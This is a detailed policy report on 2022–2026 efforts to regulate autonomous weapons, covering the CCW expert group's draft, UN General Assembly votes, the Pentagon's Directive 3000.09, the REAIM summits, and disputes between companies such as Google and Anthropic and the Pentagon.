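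The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. The day before it ended, the chair himself made one of the larger cuts to the draft. He removed a paragraph telling states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, the provision that dealt most directly with the spread of the weapons. In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the matter for possible negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers.

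That day Switzerland named three tests for the revised text: whether it was legally sound, kept the two-tier approach, and was a robust basis for further work. The United States said it was using much the same tests and that the text did well on the last two. It described its remaining concern, the accuracy of the legal statements, as "really a technical exercise". Switzerland called the text a minimum, and Brazil thought any further dilution would be "untenable".

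The technical exercise took most of the following day. American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for about 15 hours, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations brought, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The session was closed to civil society observers, and the cameras were off.

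The two delegations removed the requirements that weapons function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, a clause on "ethical considerations", and a requirement that people check targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the text also no longer mentions explainability, traceability, design or development, and that it now refers only to the law of war instead of international law more broadly. The organization attributes the changes to "certain states", including Russia and the United States, so others may have supported some of them.

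Most of these cuts followed from Washington and Moscow's principle that the text should only restate the law. Predictability, traceability and ethics are not established terms in the law of war, and the chair had acknowledged that some delegations objected to such words for that reason. The ICRC wanted its additions so that the text would do more than restate the law. The choice matters for the deleted check on targets. Many states already have a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the clause would have added that a person must do it.

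The adopted elements define autonomous weapons, restrict systems that cannot comply with the law of war, and affirm that compliance requires human control and judgement. Governments interpret even this last element differently. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey's reservations extended to the wording on human control and judgement, which in its view did not require constant direct control of a weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) analyses the definition.

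Governments that had warned against further cuts accepted them, because one objection would have left the group without a report after three years. Austria later told the United Nations preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but still called the result a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch agreed. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the group's text, 70 of them CCW parties. Those states had endorsed versions of the text from May 2025 to the start of the final session, before the cuts. According to Løvold, the mandate that seven states proposed in October would have built on the weakened elements.

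The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on its law and policy blog on 3 December 2026, again made the case for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### A loitering munition over a town

During the September session, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research ran four workshops in which delegates applied the law to imagined battles. A similar exercise makes the competing proposals easier to compare. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition over a town that holds both enemy troops and residents. The munition can find and attack targets by itself, and its crew can recall it.

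| Instruction to the munition | Total ban (2012) | ICRC position (2021) | Expert group's draft (December 2025) | China's definition (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each target to an operator and wait for approval | Allowed, if the operator has time to judge | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Attack any radar of a listed type in one district for thirty minutes | Banned | Banned unless the district is clear of civilians and their property | Allowed, with limits | Not covered |
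| Attack any military vehicle in the town, all day | Banned | Banned | Hard to justify | Not covered |
| Attack anyone carrying a rifle | Banned | Banned | No specific ban | Not covered |

In the first case the crew uses the munition much like a piloted drone. It still counts as an autonomous weapon on the chair's reading of the September definition, but the operator's decision provides the human control. If fifty targets an hour appear on the screen, the operator becomes the person Article 36 had in mind, who presses a button without really deciding.

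Hunting for radars is close to what the Harpy does now. Under the December draft, the commander would have to be able to anticipate the effects, which means knowing what is near the likely radar sites and whether people live there. The short time limit and small district make this easier. The July draft would also have required the recognition software to be adequately predictable and reliable. Without that clause, the commander must still take the precautions the law of war requires, but the elements set no separate standard for the software.

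An all-day search for vehicles is much harder to defend under the December draft. By evening the commander no longer knows who is near a truck that was parked alone in the morning, so he can hardly claim to anticipate the effects of attacking it. But the draft sets no time limit, and a government could argue that its sensors check for bystanders just before impact.

The proposals differ most on the instruction to attack people carrying rifles. A person with a rifle might be a soldier, a police officer, a farmer or a fighter trying to surrender. Under the ICRC's rule, the machine may not target people at all, so no one has to decide which. Under the expert group's draft, the weapon is unlawful only if it cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, and each government would judge that for its own software. The September text no longer includes explainability and traceability, so outsiders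 would find it harder to challenge that judgement after someone had died.

China's definition covers none of the four, since the crew can recall the munition and it attacks only what it has orders to attack.

A case from July 2026 falls between these examples. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that a Russian drone used AI to decide where and when to strike a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. A petrol station is not military by nature, but it can become a lawful target if an army refuels there. Limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would stop a machine from deciding whether that has happened. The September elements leave the question to the general law of war, which already prohibited the attack if the station had no military use. The stricter rule would have been easier to apply, but it would have protected the three civilians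 only if Russia had accepted and obeyed it.

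## Regional conferences and votes in the UN General Assembly, 2022–2026

Before the Sixth Review Conference, Human Rights Watch described the choice as either opening treaty negotiations in the CCW or leaving to start them elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty did neither. They stayed in the expert group and also began raising the subject at regional conferences and in the UN General Assembly, where no single government could block a decision. In October 2022 Austria read a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. It required no vote, but it gave Austria a list of governments that might support a resolution.

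### Regional conferences

Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference in February 2023, for Latin American and Caribbean states. More than thirty governments agreed on the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. That September the Caribbean Community, meeting in Trinidad and Tobago, adopted its own declaration. The Philippines hosted Indo-Pacific states in December, and in April 2024 West African states meeting in Sierra Leone also asked for a treaty. Later that month Austria held a conference in Vienna open to all governments, and 144 states attended.

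These meetings helped small foreign ministries most. A ministry with one or two officials for all of disarmament cannot follow weeks of expert talks in Geneva, and several Caribbean states do not belong to the CCW at all. A regional text gave such governments a position they could repeat in New York, where their votes count as much as Russia's. Canada and Norway had also relied on regional meetings in their campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Those meetings prepared governments for a treaty conference with a set date and host, but no such conference had been scheduled for autonomous weapons.

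The conferences probably did little to persuade their hosts to support a treaty, since Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone had already formed a pro-treaty group in 2021. Any effect was more likely among neighbouring states. Two months after the Caribbean declaration, five members of the Caribbean Community co-sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The conference may have influenced them, since they had played little part in the Geneva talks, but the timing does not prove it.

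When the First Committee voted paragraph by paragraph on the 2023 resolution, Russia, Belarus, Mali and North Korea tried to remove a line acknowledging the contribution of international and regional conferences. The committee kept the line by 147 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Iran objected that the paragraph referred to an event that had deliberately excluded some states, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

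### A deadline of 2026

On 5 October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly asked governments to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. They wanted the negotiations finished by 2026. The appeal's purpose was "to shield present and future generations from the consequences of their use", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024).

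Neither Guterres nor Spoljaric could convene negotiations or vote in them, but their appeal gave campaigners a deadline to hold governments to. The deadline was 2026, when the CCW's next Review Conference was also due. It was ambitious because they had no host like Canada, which had hosted the landmine treaty process that finished in only 14 months, and because the governments they were asking for a treaty included the objectors.

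The Assembly never adopted the deadline, and its references to the Secretary-General's request became milder. The 2024 resolution noted his repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" of a binding instrument. The 2025 resolution noted his calls "to commence negotiations" and added his remark that work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction". Negotiations had still not begun, so the new wording was partly a factual update. It also let states drop the deadline from the text without voting against it.

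Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, when Spoljaric again called for a legally binding instrument (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). They had wanted a treaty finished by the end of that year, but in November Guterres was still urging states to move towards negotiating one, in a video message to the Review Conference (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Richard Lennane of the ICRC told Løvold that states preparing draft mandates that autumn were responding to the appeal. Lennane works for one of the two organisations that issued it, and the seven states behind the October mandate had wanted a treaty for some time, so the appeal may have affected their timing more than their aims.

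### Four resolutions

Austria sponsored the first Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has introduced others since. Each goes to the First Committee in late October or November and then to the full Assembly, normally in December. The table lists votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Resolution | What it asks for | First Committee | Full Assembly | Opponents and changes of side |
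|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia vote no in committee; the United States votes yes |
| 79/62 (2024) | Two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea and Russia vote no; North Korea had abstained in committee in 2023, and India no longer votes no |
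| 80/57 (2025) | CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | The United States, Israel and Burundi join the three opponents of 2024; Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstain |
| Draft L.37 (October 2026) | The CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" | 163–5–9 | | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States vote no |

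#### Support stayed level

Campaigners announced the full Assembly's 166 votes in favor in December 2024 as a record, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) took them as a sign that treaty talks were urgent. Most of the increase from 152 a year earlier came from higher attendance. In 2024, 184 delegations took part, compared with 167 in 2023, when the Assembly voted three days before Christmas. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada as the states that raised the 2024 total from 161 in committee to 166.

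A fairer comparison uses only the committee votes. Among delegations that voted or abstained, 93% were in favour in 2023, 91% in 2024, and 92% in both 2025 and 2026. Votes in favour fell to 156 in 2025, when the number of delegations voting or abstaining also fell, from 177 to 169.

The vote total stayed flat, but this can still be an achievement because the text became more demanding. Governments voted for a report in 2023 and for negotiations in 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained every year that the resolutions were too weak, and its *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for cutting back that year's text. Austria's approach was to ask for a little more each year while keeping almost every government's support, and measured by votes it worked.

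#### What "an instrument" leaves open

The 2026 resolution does not say that the instrument should be legally binding. Like the expert group's 2023 task, it allows for voluntary guidelines, which the United States and Russia have said they prefer. In the preamble to the 2025 resolution, 80/57, the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's calls for a "legally binding instrument", but noting them does not commit it to anything.

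All four resolutions also leave the work to Geneva, where the states outvoted in New York keep their veto. That probably explains many of the yes votes, including Britain's. Britain did not join the September 2025 statement by 42 states, 14 of them in NATO, that Article 36 reported. Less than three months later it evidently voted for "future negotiations" in resolution 80/57, since it took part in the Assembly's voting on 1 December and is not listed as opposing or abstaining.

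#### Who sponsors the text

Sponsoring a resolution commits a state more than voting for it does. Stop Killer Robots lists 43 sponsors in 2023 (including Austria), 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. NATO members account for most of the decline. Fifteen of them sponsored the first resolution in 2023, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but only Belgium, Croatia and Norway sponsored the 2024 resolution, and only Belgium sponsored the one in 2025. Brazil became a sponsor in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela did in 2025.

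Fourteen of the NATO governments joined the September 2025 statement in Geneva, so they had not turned against rules on autonomous weapons. A likelier reason is that the 2023 resolution only commissioned a report, whereas the 2024 one created a new meeting outside the CCW. They were willing to negotiate in the CCW, where the United States had a veto, but less willing to be seen building an alternative to it.

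### How the United States changed sides

The United States voted for the resolution in November 2023. Its delegate said that all member states' views should be heard, but that the United States would not support "the creation of a parallel process" or anything that weakened the CCW's expert group. The United States was not among the three opponents in 2024, but it voted no in 2025 and again in October 2026.

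One possible explanation is that the text had moved too far towards negotiations. The 2024 resolution only noted the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations, while 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements with future negotiations in view. But 80/57 also moved closer to the American condition by dropping the New York consultations, the nearest thing to a parallel process, and directing everything to the expert group. If Washington was still applying its 2023 standard, it had less to object to on that point.

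The other votes of 1 December 2025 suggest that the US opposition came more from a change in how Washington treats UN resolutions after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 than from a new judgement about autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United States also opposed a resolution on AI in the military domain that did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva. It was one of two states to vote against a text about preventing an arms race in outer space, which 177 states supported. If the cause was this broad, a campaign could not have prevented the change by drafting the autonomous weapons resolution more carefully.

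Russia consistently voted against the resolutions. In 2023 its delegate repeated the arguments Russia had made in Geneva and complained that the resolution discussed only risks. The 2025 text recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", but Russia still opposed it.

Poland and Argentina are smaller cases of the same kind. Neither opposed the first resolution or abstained on it in committee, but both abstained on 80/57. Poland was then leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia. Argentina had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in the 2010s but elected a very different government in late 2023. India moved the other way. It voted no in 2023, but in December 2025 it was not listed as opposing or abstaining, so it either voted for the resolution or stayed away.

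### Two days in New York

The 2023 resolution had requested a report from the Secretary-General, which came out in 2024. Many of the governments and organisations that submitted views were frustrated that the expert group had made no notable progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Austria and its co-sponsors then proposed that all member states meet to discuss the report.

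The consultations took place in New York in May 2025. Their advantages over Geneva were that states outside the CCW could take part and that delegates could discuss ethics and human rights, which the expert group, working within the law of war, mostly leaves aside. To protect the expert group, however, the resolution that created the consultations required them to be "in full complementarity with" the group's mandate and to support it, so the delegates in New York could not draft anything.

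Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that 96 states attended the May 2025 meeting in New York, about half the UN's membership and 70 fewer than had voted for the resolution in December 2024. Campaigners urged governments to meet there again in 2026 and to make a treaty the stated goal. Resolution 80/57 only encouraged states "to conduct further exchanges", without specifying where, when or about what. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic attributes this to opposition from some states, which it does not name, but still counts the May meeting as a success for supporters of a treaty.

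The sponsors gave up a second round of consultations in return for the phrase about future negotiations. If the aim was to put pressure on the Review Conference, this was a reasonable trade, since another two days of discussion would have produced no text. But the New York meeting was the only standing alternative to Geneva that the Assembly had created, and after 2025 the objectors no longer had to worry that it might grow.

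A second forum stretches small delegations further, which is a fair argument against it. The worry that military powers would ignore rules made without them is a weaker objection, because every state was free to attend the talks. Russia and the United States could have made their case in New York as well as in Geneva, though in New York they would not have had the power to decide how the discussion ended.

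### Counting the states that want new law

By May 2020, 30 states had called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, Løvold reported that 130 supported a new treaty. The two figures measure different things, although campaigners often present them as a single rising trend.

The 30 states had asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. As campaigners turned to the two-tier approach, they began counting governments that wanted a legally binding instrument of any kind, even a protocol that only restated the law of war. The December 2021 count of 68 states already used this broader criterion, so the rise from 68 to 130 measures growth better than the rise from 30 to 130.

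Automated Decision Research, the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, keeps the list of states that want a treaty. It relies on governments' public statements, so readers can check its entries. But a regional text such as the Belén Communiqué can commit thirty governments at once, so part of the increase since 2021 probably came from a handful of conferences rather than dozens of separate national decisions. More than 120 states were on the list by 2025. Growth has been slow since then, and most governments willing to call for a treaty have now done so.

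A government's old statements may also no longer reflect its policy. Argentina, China and Nicaragua were among the 30 states counted in 2020 as calling for a ban, though China wanted to ban only use. All three abstained on Resolution 80/57 in December 2025. Abstaining on one resolution does not withdraw an earlier position, but it is more recent evidence. A list of declarations collected over more than a decade will not show the change unless its keepers remove names.

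At least 33 of the 163 states that voted in October 2026 to negotiate "an instrument" had not asked for a binding one, since only 130 states backed a treaty. The true number is a little higher, because the 2020 list included the Holy See and Palestine, which have no vote in the Assembly.

The number of states calling the expert group's draft ready for negotiation, a narrower measure of support, grew faster, from 42 in September 2025 to 76 a year later. These governments endorsed a particular text in the forum where they would have to negotiate it, which commits them to more than general support for a treaty would. The 2025 resolution came between the two dates and may have helped, but so may news from Ukraine and the approaching Review Conference.

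### What the votes changed

The clearest possible effect on the Geneva talks is the expert group's new mandate. The First Committee approved the first resolution on 1 November 2023. About two weeks later the CCW's parties, including Russia, told the group to formulate elements of an instrument, a more specific task than the one they had agreed on in 2021. Russia had just told the committee that the expert group was the only suitable forum and was working successfully. That gave Russia some reason to let the group produce something, since another year without results would have strengthened the case for moving the talks to New York. No official has given this explanation on record. The mandate was also easy to accept because it called for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so Russia might have agreed to it anyway.

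Governments used the votes to press the CCW. In October 2026 Belgium told the First Committee that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention. Egypt wanted negotiations to finish within a fixed period. Three weeks after 163 states asked the Review Conference to advance to negotiations, it reached an agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

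The votes also put each government's position on record. In 2021, Russia's objection spared other opponents from having to object themselves, but in the General Assembly each delegation has to vote for itself. Five governments are now publicly on record as objectors. Two of them, the United States and Israel, changed how they vote, and there is no sign that being on the list has harmed them. Governments that voted yes all four times also remain free to build and use the weapons.

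The majority could have done more with its votes, as the Assembly had on other weapons. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, at a conference that worked by consensus. The Assembly adopted the same text within a week, by 154 votes to 3. In December 2016 the Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with only 113 states in favour. The nuclear powers stayed away from the talks, and supporters adopted the treaty seven months after the vote. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of them a nuclear power.

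Some supporters of rules on autonomous weapons object to how governments made these earlier treaties. Cuba, a sponsor of the 2025 resolution, told the First Committee in 2023 that governments had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty prematurely and without consensus. Egypt voted for the first resolution and said that an algorithm must never have full control over decisions to kill. It objects to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties partly because governments negotiated them outside the UN. Egypt's objection is an argument for negotiating in the General Assembly rather than at a conference like the ones in Ottawa and Oslo, while Cuba's is an argument against both.

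Negotiations in the Assembly would also show how many of the 163 states that voted in favour wanted a treaty, and how many supported only a request that Russia and the United States could refuse. If the nuclear ban is a guide, support would fall by dozens of states but still be enough to start negotiations. Austria also helped lead the nuclear ban effort, but its resolution of October 2026 again asked the CCW to negotiate.

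## Limits outside treaties: declarations, summits and company contracts

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first report on autonomous weapons, the US Defense Department issued its own rules on them. Officials had started drafting the rules well before the report came out, so the campaign did not cause them. But the rules let Washington answer later calls for a treaty by arguing that a responsible government could regulate these weapons by itself. More voluntary limits followed, in declarations, at summits and in talks between the American and Chinese presidents. Companies also tried to restrict what armed forces did with their software, and in 2026 one of them sued the Pentagon.

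### The American directive

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in 2023. It sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive separates weapons that select and engage targets on their own from those whose operators can watch and stop an attack. A third category, "semi-autonomous", covers weapons, including many guided missiles, that engage only targets or specific groups of targets an operator has picked. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

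The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different three to approve it again before the armed forces field it. It doesn't ban any of these weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in case of "urgent military need". Testers must also show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it finishes its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. If the weapon changes, for instance through machine learning, it must go through the tests again.

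The ICRC also wants limits on time and area, but its limits would protect civilians even from an attack that a commander had planned badly. The directive's limits keep the weapon to the commander's plan. The original 2012 text had the same priority. The Federation of American Scientists explained that it aimed to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. A weapon that reliably kills the people its commander intends to kill meets that standard.

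The 2023 revision changed little. Michael Horowitz, whose survey experiments had questioned the campaign's polls, was by then running the Pentagon office responsible for the policy. Breaking Defense reported that he called the update "not a major policy change" and confirmed that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to name any system that had gone through it. Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to tell the defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress of any waiver. The public may learn much less than legislators do.

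#### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Freedberg (2026) described the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's limits on military AI. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would manage the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The Pentagon had published nothing by the deadline of 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its elements. American diplomats were therefore negotiating over "human judgment" while the Pentagon was rewriting the rules that require it.

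A revision need not weaken the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon still pictures an autonomous weapon as a drone or munition, although the software that assigns targets to many drones may soon make the lethal decision. It proposes extending the definition to that software, which would bring more systems under review. It also calls for faster experiments, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. But it concedes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, so Russia's lead may be smaller than the paper suggests. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the definitions without a wholesale rewrite.

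The Pentagon's spending plans have changed much more than its rules. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for the 2027 budget year was about $54 billion. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) describes plans, set out at the end of September 2026, for a command that will develop autonomous and robotic forces across the services and should begin work in late 2027. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command, according to a 2 December report, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Not all of this money will buy weapons that choose their own targets, but the directive has evidently not discouraged the United States from investing in them.

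### A declaration and three summits

In 2023 the United States began asking other governments to accept similar rules. It presented a draft declaration in February and issued the final version, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, on 9 November. States that endorse it agree to review military AI for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train staff, test systems and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military AI, but it bans nothing and provides for no inspections. The February draft also asked states to keep human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

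By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners. Russia, China and India had not.

Meanwhile the Netherlands and South Korea had started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit produced a document that states could endorse without taking on legal obligations.

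| Text | Date | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Russia endorsed none of the four. Israel, which has some of the most advanced programmes, endorsed the American declaration but is not on the A Coruña list.

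RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements soon after the A Coruña summit. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still well below Seoul's total. RSIS also observed that this was the first summit text that neither the United States nor China endorsed, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit.

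Stricter terms are an unlikely cause of the drop, since the text remained voluntary. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign anything jointly (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). The report also mentions a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government would accept limits if it trusted its rivals to do the same. Both explanations fit the list of absentees. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had just left the Mine Ban Treaty, did not sign, although Finland, which also left, did. The American refusal also fits Washington's votes against UN resolutions two months earlier.

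Over three years, the United States went from promoting voluntary rules to declining to endorse a set of them, and China went from signing to abstaining. Their public positions changed, but nobody has shown that either country changed a weapon because it signed these texts or stayed away from them.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The two governments have had slightly more success in private. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their accounts of the meeting. Two months earlier China had declined to endorse the Seoul text, which also called for human control over nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covered only the decision itself, while the Seoul text covered every action critical to informing it, which would include the early-warning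 and analysis systems that advise leaders.

Neither leader gave up much. No government is known to want a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, and a president has strong personal reasons to keep that decision. The statement still has some value in reassuring each rival, since each can worry about what the other might automate in a crisis. It does not apply to loitering munitions or drones.

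By one account, Presidents Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with "SI" (super intelligence), the administration's term for AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

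No written statement from the talks contains such an agreement. China's account referred in general terms to keeping AI under human control. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent's own descriptions also differ in scope. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". An officer who orders a swarm to attack everything in a district would satisfy the last version, even if the swarm then acts on its own. The United States and China could honour that promise while building every weapon campaigners object to. The same month, American delegates in Geneva opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

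The Shenzhen talks still count as a small change in what the American government says. The administration had rejected the A Coruña text and ordered a rewrite of its own directive, yet it presented human involvement on television as an achievement. Bessent may simply have wanted good news from a summit with few trade results, but he evidently thought the idea would be popular.

### Google's workers and Project Maven

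Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, so employees and executives can try to set limits that diplomats have failed to agree on. The best-known early attempt was at Google, which supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017 that used machine learning to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned.

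The software did not fire anything, and Google described the work as non-offensive. The workers were concerned that a system that finds targets is a big step towards one that attacks them, and that Google had no rule against going on to build one.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out using its AI in weapons or in surveillance that violated international norms.

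The workers' victory lasted about seven years. In February 2025 Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the open letters of 2015 and 2017, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security. Google DeepMind had also signed FLI's 2018 pledge, but that did not stop Google, its parent company, from dropping its own rule.

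The workers changed their employer's conduct for several years, which is more than most petitions achieve, but they hardly affected the Pentagon. Other contractors took over the work, and in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, an official programme with lasting funding.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic's management set the limits and kept to them, though the company lost much more by doing so. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company wanted to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence but that present models were too unreliable to run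 them.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic refused to drop its limits. In late February Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI, its main rival, made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

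The penalty went beyond losing a contract. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it. Anthropic sued in March, calling the designation an "unlawful campaign of retaliation".

#### The ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government would probably fight the ruling. A separate, narrower case was still pending at the federal appeals court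 in Washington.

Lin's final order permanently blocks the punitive measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The court protected Anthropic's right to refuse without deciding whether its limits were wise. A company that refuses now has some protection against retaliation elsewhere in its business, but it can still lose the contract, and the next supplier need not ask for the same limits.

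#### Who should draw the line?

The Pentagon has a serious case. Elected leaders answer to voters and commanders answer to courts martial, while a chief executive answers mainly to shareholders. If a supplier could switch off or alter software during an operation, soldiers might die because of a company's decision. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that directs its drones, as it owns its nuclear arsenal.

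This argument is strongest against a company that can interfere with a system already in use. It is weaker against terms the buyer can read before signing, since a buyer that dislikes them can go elsewhere. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, separates the two issues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Trump's June memorandum settled who controls a deployed system by forbidding suppliers to disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It left open who decides which uses are lawful, a decision Nguyen thinks Congress should make.

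"Any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it appears when the law is unsettled. A supplier that accepts the phrase also accepts the US government's view that existing law permits autonomous weapons, which diplomats in Geneva dispute. Anthropic's exclusion of "fully autonomous weapons" was also open to dispute. A language model is unlikely to steer a drone, but it might rank the targets that drones attack, and Pentagon definitions that concentrate on munitions would make it unclear whether the exclusion covers that.

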